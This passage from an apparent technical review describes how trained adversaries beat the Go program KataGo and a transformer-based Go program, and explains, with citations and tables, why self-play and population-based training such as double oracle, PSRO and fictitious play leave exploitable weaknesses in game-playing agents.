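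In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that captured a larger, longer ring. The adversary won more than half its games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

KataGo's repairs did make the attack harder. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 V100 days to train, 65% more than the original adversary, and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original. Its training compute was 9% of KataGo's, down from 10%, but only because KataGo's own training compute had nearly doubled. The May 2024 network is the newest one tested, so these results do not show whether later versions are still vulnerable.

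### Repeated retraining and a different network

A defence against one attack might fail only because it covers too few variations, so Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary to beat the updated KataGo.

The retrained program won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just practised against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But training the adversary further usually produced a new one that could beat the program. All these adversaries captured rings, and they differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and of the small group inside it. A person would hardly notice these differences, but what the network learned about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to another.

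The researchers also trained a separate adversary against the final program, starting from an early network that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still discovered a version of that attack. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so nine rounds of retraining had provided some protection. Retraining had also weakened the program in ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining the program, which limited how many variations the program could practise against.

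For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation that convolutional networks cause the problem. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

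In total, the adversary used 4.7 times as much computing as its victim, the transformer program, mostly in the original attack on KataGo. The further training took about 409 V100 days, 73% of the 563 used to train the victim. The result is better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how little computing someone would need to exploit it. A program without a convolutional network made the same mistake, although a much deeper transformer might not. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training, which all these programs share, a likely remaining explanation.

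## Why self-play populations leave such weaknesses

The Go programs that lost to trained attackers had learned by self-play, and AlphaStar's agents had trained against hundreds of stored opponents. Researchers have proposed several overlapping reasons why such training can leave large weaknesses, and some have much better experimental support than others.

### A population is only safe against its own members

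Suppose a population has three members, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Its equilibrium is to pick a member at random for each game. No member can beat this mixture on average, so its exploitability within the population is zero.

Now suppose the rules allow a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The table shows what the player choosing the row wins.

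| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The well wins two-thirds of its games against the uniform mixture of rock, paper and scissors and loses the rest, for an average payoff of 1/3 per game. The population's equilibrium is therefore exploitable for 1/3, but this would not show up in any number of games among its three members.

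In the equilibrium of the full game, a player chooses paper, scissors and the well a third of the time each. A perfect player would never choose rock, because the well gets an equal or better result against every move. The population was playing rock in a third of its games.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

One remedy is to keep looking outside the population for a strategy that beats it. An algorithm called double oracle does this systematically:

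1. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the algorithm computes an equilibrium of the small game in which only those are allowed.
2. It searches the full game for each player's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
3. If either best response earns more than the small game's equilibrium does, the algorithm adds it to that player's set and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

Starting from rock alone, the algorithm may add paper, then scissors, then the well before it stops. It must stop in any finite game, because every round adds a new strategy. When it does, no strategy in the full game improves on the small game's equilibrium, so that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

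Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case the algorithm has to list every strategy in the game. Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic strategies that behave differently, according to Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*.

Exact best responses are also impractical to compute in large games, so Lanctot and colleagues replaced them with learned ones in a method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO begins with a player that moves at random. In each round, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new agent for each player against a mixture of the opponent's existing agents. It then estimates the new agents' results by simulation and recalculates the mixtures. With suitable rules for choosing the mixtures, PSRO becomes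 an approximate version of fictitious play or double oracle.

The guarantee now depends on the quality of the learned responses. If each response earns within ε of what a true best response would, and neither improves on the population's equilibrium, then the equilibrium is exploitable for at most ε, averaged over the two seats. But checking ε requires knowing how much the best response would win. If the learner never tries the well, its response falls short by 1/3, and PSRO stops at the uniform mixture with no sign that anything is wrong.

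Lanctot and colleagues also saw that new agents trained only against equilibrium mixtures don't learn how to play in some parts of the game, because play against those mixtures never reaches them. As a compromise, the researchers gave every agent in the population a minimum chance of being the training opponent.

AlphaStar's exploiters were a less formal way of adding missing strategies, but exploiters can go out of date. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions. The attack that beat the latest version worked well on an intermediate version but not on the early one. They concluded that different versions have different weaknesses, so beating an old attacker, or an old copy of itself, is weak evidence that a program has no new ones.

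### What fictitious play needs in order to converge

In fictitious play, each new version is a best response to the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the first five versions could be rock, paper, paper, scissors and scissors. Their average plays rock 20% of the time and the other two moves 40% each, so an opponent can gain an average of 0.2 points per game against it. As the process continues, the average approaches playing each move a third of the time.

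The proof that this works in every two-player zero-sum game covers only the average of the past versions and does not extend to the latest one. Each version in the example always makes the same move, so an opponent can exploit it for a full point. Playing the average in a longer game means picking a past version at random before the game and using it until the end.

The method works with approximate best responses only if they are good approximations, and in a large game each would require a complete reinforcement-learning run. The convergence proof does not cover AlphaStar's training or deployment, because its main agents kept learning while their opponents changed, and DeepMind sent three final agents to the public ladder instead of a mixture of old ones.

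Even with exact best responses, fictitious play can be slow. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran it for 512 iterations on small board games with hidden moves, where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In three of the four games, exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29. A version of CFR called discounted CFR got it down to about 0.001 or less in the same number of iterations. (The formula in the appendix adds the two seats together instead of averaging them, so the figures may need halving.)

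By contrast, fictitious play found a near-perfect solution to the fourth game, dark hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins without randomising. This fits the general picture, because the problem is easier for a method that collects deterministic strategies when one of them is enough.

Ordinary self-play has less theory behind it than fictitious play. *Student of Games* notes that in games with hidden information, standard reinforcement learning in self-play is not guaranteed to reduce exploitability as training continues. The program in that paper, which combines self-play with CFR-based search, became less exploitable with more training and more search in Leduc poker and on a small Scotland Yard map.

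### Positions that self-play rarely visits

A network learns to evaluate the positions it sees in training. In self-play, both sides avoid moves they consider bad, so large classes of positions may hardly ever come up, though an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

KataGo's predictions fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the error in KataGo's win predictions in ordinary self-play games with the error in games it lost to the cyclic adversary. In the lost games, the error was higher for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only around 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary won nearly every game, so looking only at losses can't explain much of the difference.

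That comparison doesn't show what would have happened if KataGo had visited such positions more often. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea directly in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, including a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes.

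The researchers made positions in Goofspiel harder to reach without changing the game's strategy. To choose a card, a player had to walk across a grid to the matching square, with just enough time to get there, and forfeited if they missed it. The opponent could not see or affect the walk, so the researchers could convert a trained player's behaviour into a strategy for ordinary Goofspiel with an option to forfeit, and calculate its exploitability exactly.

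Ordinary self-play reached low exploitability without the walk. With a walk of 10 steps, exploitability stalled at around 4 to 6. With 20 steps, it stayed at about 6.0, which the researchers describe as no meaningful learning. They then started training games from positions in 1,000 recorded games, whose players walked correctly but chose their cards at random. Exploitability fell much further at both distances, even though the recorded players were poor strategists.

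The experiment is strong evidence that self-play agents can be exploitable because they fail to reach some positions. But its agents were very weak because they kept forfeiting, whereas KataGo played superbly in almost every position and badly in one kind.

Starting games from chosen positions can also do harm when information is hidden. Lanier and colleagues built a small game in which the second player must guess what the first player has done. When training always began at the second player's turn, with the first player's action chosen at random, the second player learned the wrong odds for that action, and exploitability settled above 0.7. The researchers largely fixed this by starting half the games normally and telling the agents which kind of game they were in.

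Go has no hidden information, so KataGo's developer could add ring positions to its training without this risk. But training on some kinds of ring did not reliably protect KataGo against others, so the rarity of these positions in self-play can't fully explain the weakness.

### Whether cycles shrink as players improve

Some games make self-play harder because they contain many non-transitive cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that in games people enjoy, these cycles matter less as players improve. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at each skill level. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

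"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormously long. In the proof, players use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves, then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the designated loser throws the game. If each player can send *n* bits before the result is decided, the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ players, including one giant cycle. In Go, each side can send about 1,000 bits by filling half the board in a chosen order, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play this way to win, and the proof doesn't cover cycles among strong players.

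In experiments, the researchers collected about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by running two standard search methods with different amounts of search and different random seeds. They then sorted each pool into layers. The first layer contains the players used in the pool's equilibrium, the second contains those used in the equilibrium of the remaining players, and so on. The layers were largest at middling skill and small at the top.

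The width of a layer affects how large a training population has to be. If a population includes a whole layer, any new player that beats every member must belong to a higher layer. In simulated training on the collected players, small populations cycled through the same players, but populations above a certain size reached the strongest player in almost every game. On this view, a population needs to be large early in training and can be smaller once its members are strong.

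Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence that cycles persist at high levels of skill, because KataGo, the adversary and amateurs form one.

The attack also exposes a weakness in the layer method, which is that adding one player can change the layers of the others. If the pool contains only KataGo and an amateur, KataGo is the first layer and the amateur is the second. If we add the adversary and treat each result as certain, the amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium then uses all three equally, so they share a single layer.

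Most of the pools that Czarnecki and colleagues studied contained no player trained to beat another, and the Go pool they discuss in detail used a 3 × 3 board. The narrow upper layers they found may therefore be partly due to which players were included. They acknowledge that a learning program may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat its current opponents, and they mention AlphaStar's exploiters and the exploits people found in OpenAI Five.

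The theory could still be right about play close to perfection. KataGo may be superhuman but still far from perfect, which would put it in the wide part of the spinning top. In that case, developers can take little reassurance from the theory, because a program that beats every human may still be in the region where a beginner's strategy can defeat it.

### Comparing training methods by exact exploitability

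If ordinary self-play were the main problem, methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR should produce agents that are harder to exploit. Most earlier studies tested this in tiny games such as Leduc poker or by playing agents against one another. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds.

One game was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others were tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 hex with the opponent's moves hidden, each in two versions. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in one version and loses the turn in the other. The games have between 6 and 27 million decision points, compared with 936 in Leduc.

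The researchers tested seven algorithms. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, three times per setting, for 5,250 training runs. They then ran the best five settings for each algorithm in each game ten more times, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

| Algorithm | Basis | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | General-purpose learning in self-play | Lowest, and about equal |
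| R-NaD | The method behind DeepNash | Sometimes close to the lowest, usually higher |
| NFSP | Fictitious play with neural networks | Sometimes close to the lowest, usually higher |
| PSRO | Double oracle with learned responses | High in most games, with occasional perfect results in dark hex |
| ESCHER | CFR with neural networks | High in every game |

PSRO did especially badly considering its theoretical guarantee. In each of the four board games, at least half of its settings produced an exploitability above 0.98, where 1 means a best response wins every game. Training each response for 20 times as many games made the better settings worse. This may be because longer training left time for fewer responses, if the total amount of training stayed the same.

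The simpler methods depended heavily on the entropy bonus, a reward for keeping play unpredictable. The best values averaged between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Some of self-play's poor reputation may therefore come from researchers using settings meant for one-player problems, where no opponent can exploit predictable play.

Exploitability was low but still above zero. In a separate check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained MMD on the version of dark hex in which a player loses their turn after a failed move, and estimated its exploitability at 0.20. At that level, an attacker would win 60% of games if there are no draws.

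The researchers had predicted that the general-purpose methods would do well, and they tuned the competing methods themselves, so they published all the runs and settings for others to check. They stress that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and that every method still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. The results therefore don't rule out fictitious play or double oracle for larger games, but they show that a convergence proof for the exact algorithm is weak evidence of how well a neural-network version will perform with limited training.

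### Follow-up work in 2026

A fixed entropy bonus rewards some randomness even where one move is clearly best. *NashDreamer* (2026) explains that MMD with such a bonus settles on a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make large mistakes less often than small ones but never stop making either. MMD's exploitability therefore stays above zero however long training lasts. Developers often reduce the bonus over time, but the paper's authors know of no proof that MMD then converges.

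Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, pushed an agent toward a running average of its own recent network weights instead of toward playing every move equally often. This still encourages the agent to vary its play, but only among moves it has been finding useful.

They compared this with PPO under two schedules for reducing the entropy bonus, one of them from the Stratego program Ataraxos. They tested three small games, each in its original form, with a forfeit move, and with the grid walk. The new method had lower exploitability in most of the nine cases, and its advantage was most consistent where many strategies were bad. In a rock-paper-scissors variant with the grid walk, it converged within 2 million steps, while one PPO version learned nothing for about 7 million steps and the other remained highly exploitable.

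The result from Maidment and colleagues suggests how the entropy bonus can fail in a big game. While the bonus is strong, the agent wastes time on moves that always lose. Once the bonus is weak enough for the agent to avoid them, it may no longer stop the agent from settling on one predictable strategy.

The advantage did not clearly carry over to a fighting game. *FootsiesGym* (2026) froze agents trained with EMAgnet, with two versions of PPO and with the opponent selection used for AlphaStar, then trained a PPO attacker against each. The attackers did not win significantly more or less against either version of PPO than against any other method. These results are only lower bounds on exploitability, so the methods may still differ.

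A similar comparison in another fighting game gave equally little support to the more elaborate methods. The attackers in *Reinforcement Learning* won 94% of games against the league-trained agent and 91% to 96%, depending on the side of the screen, against agents trained by a simple method in which two PPO learners train against each other.
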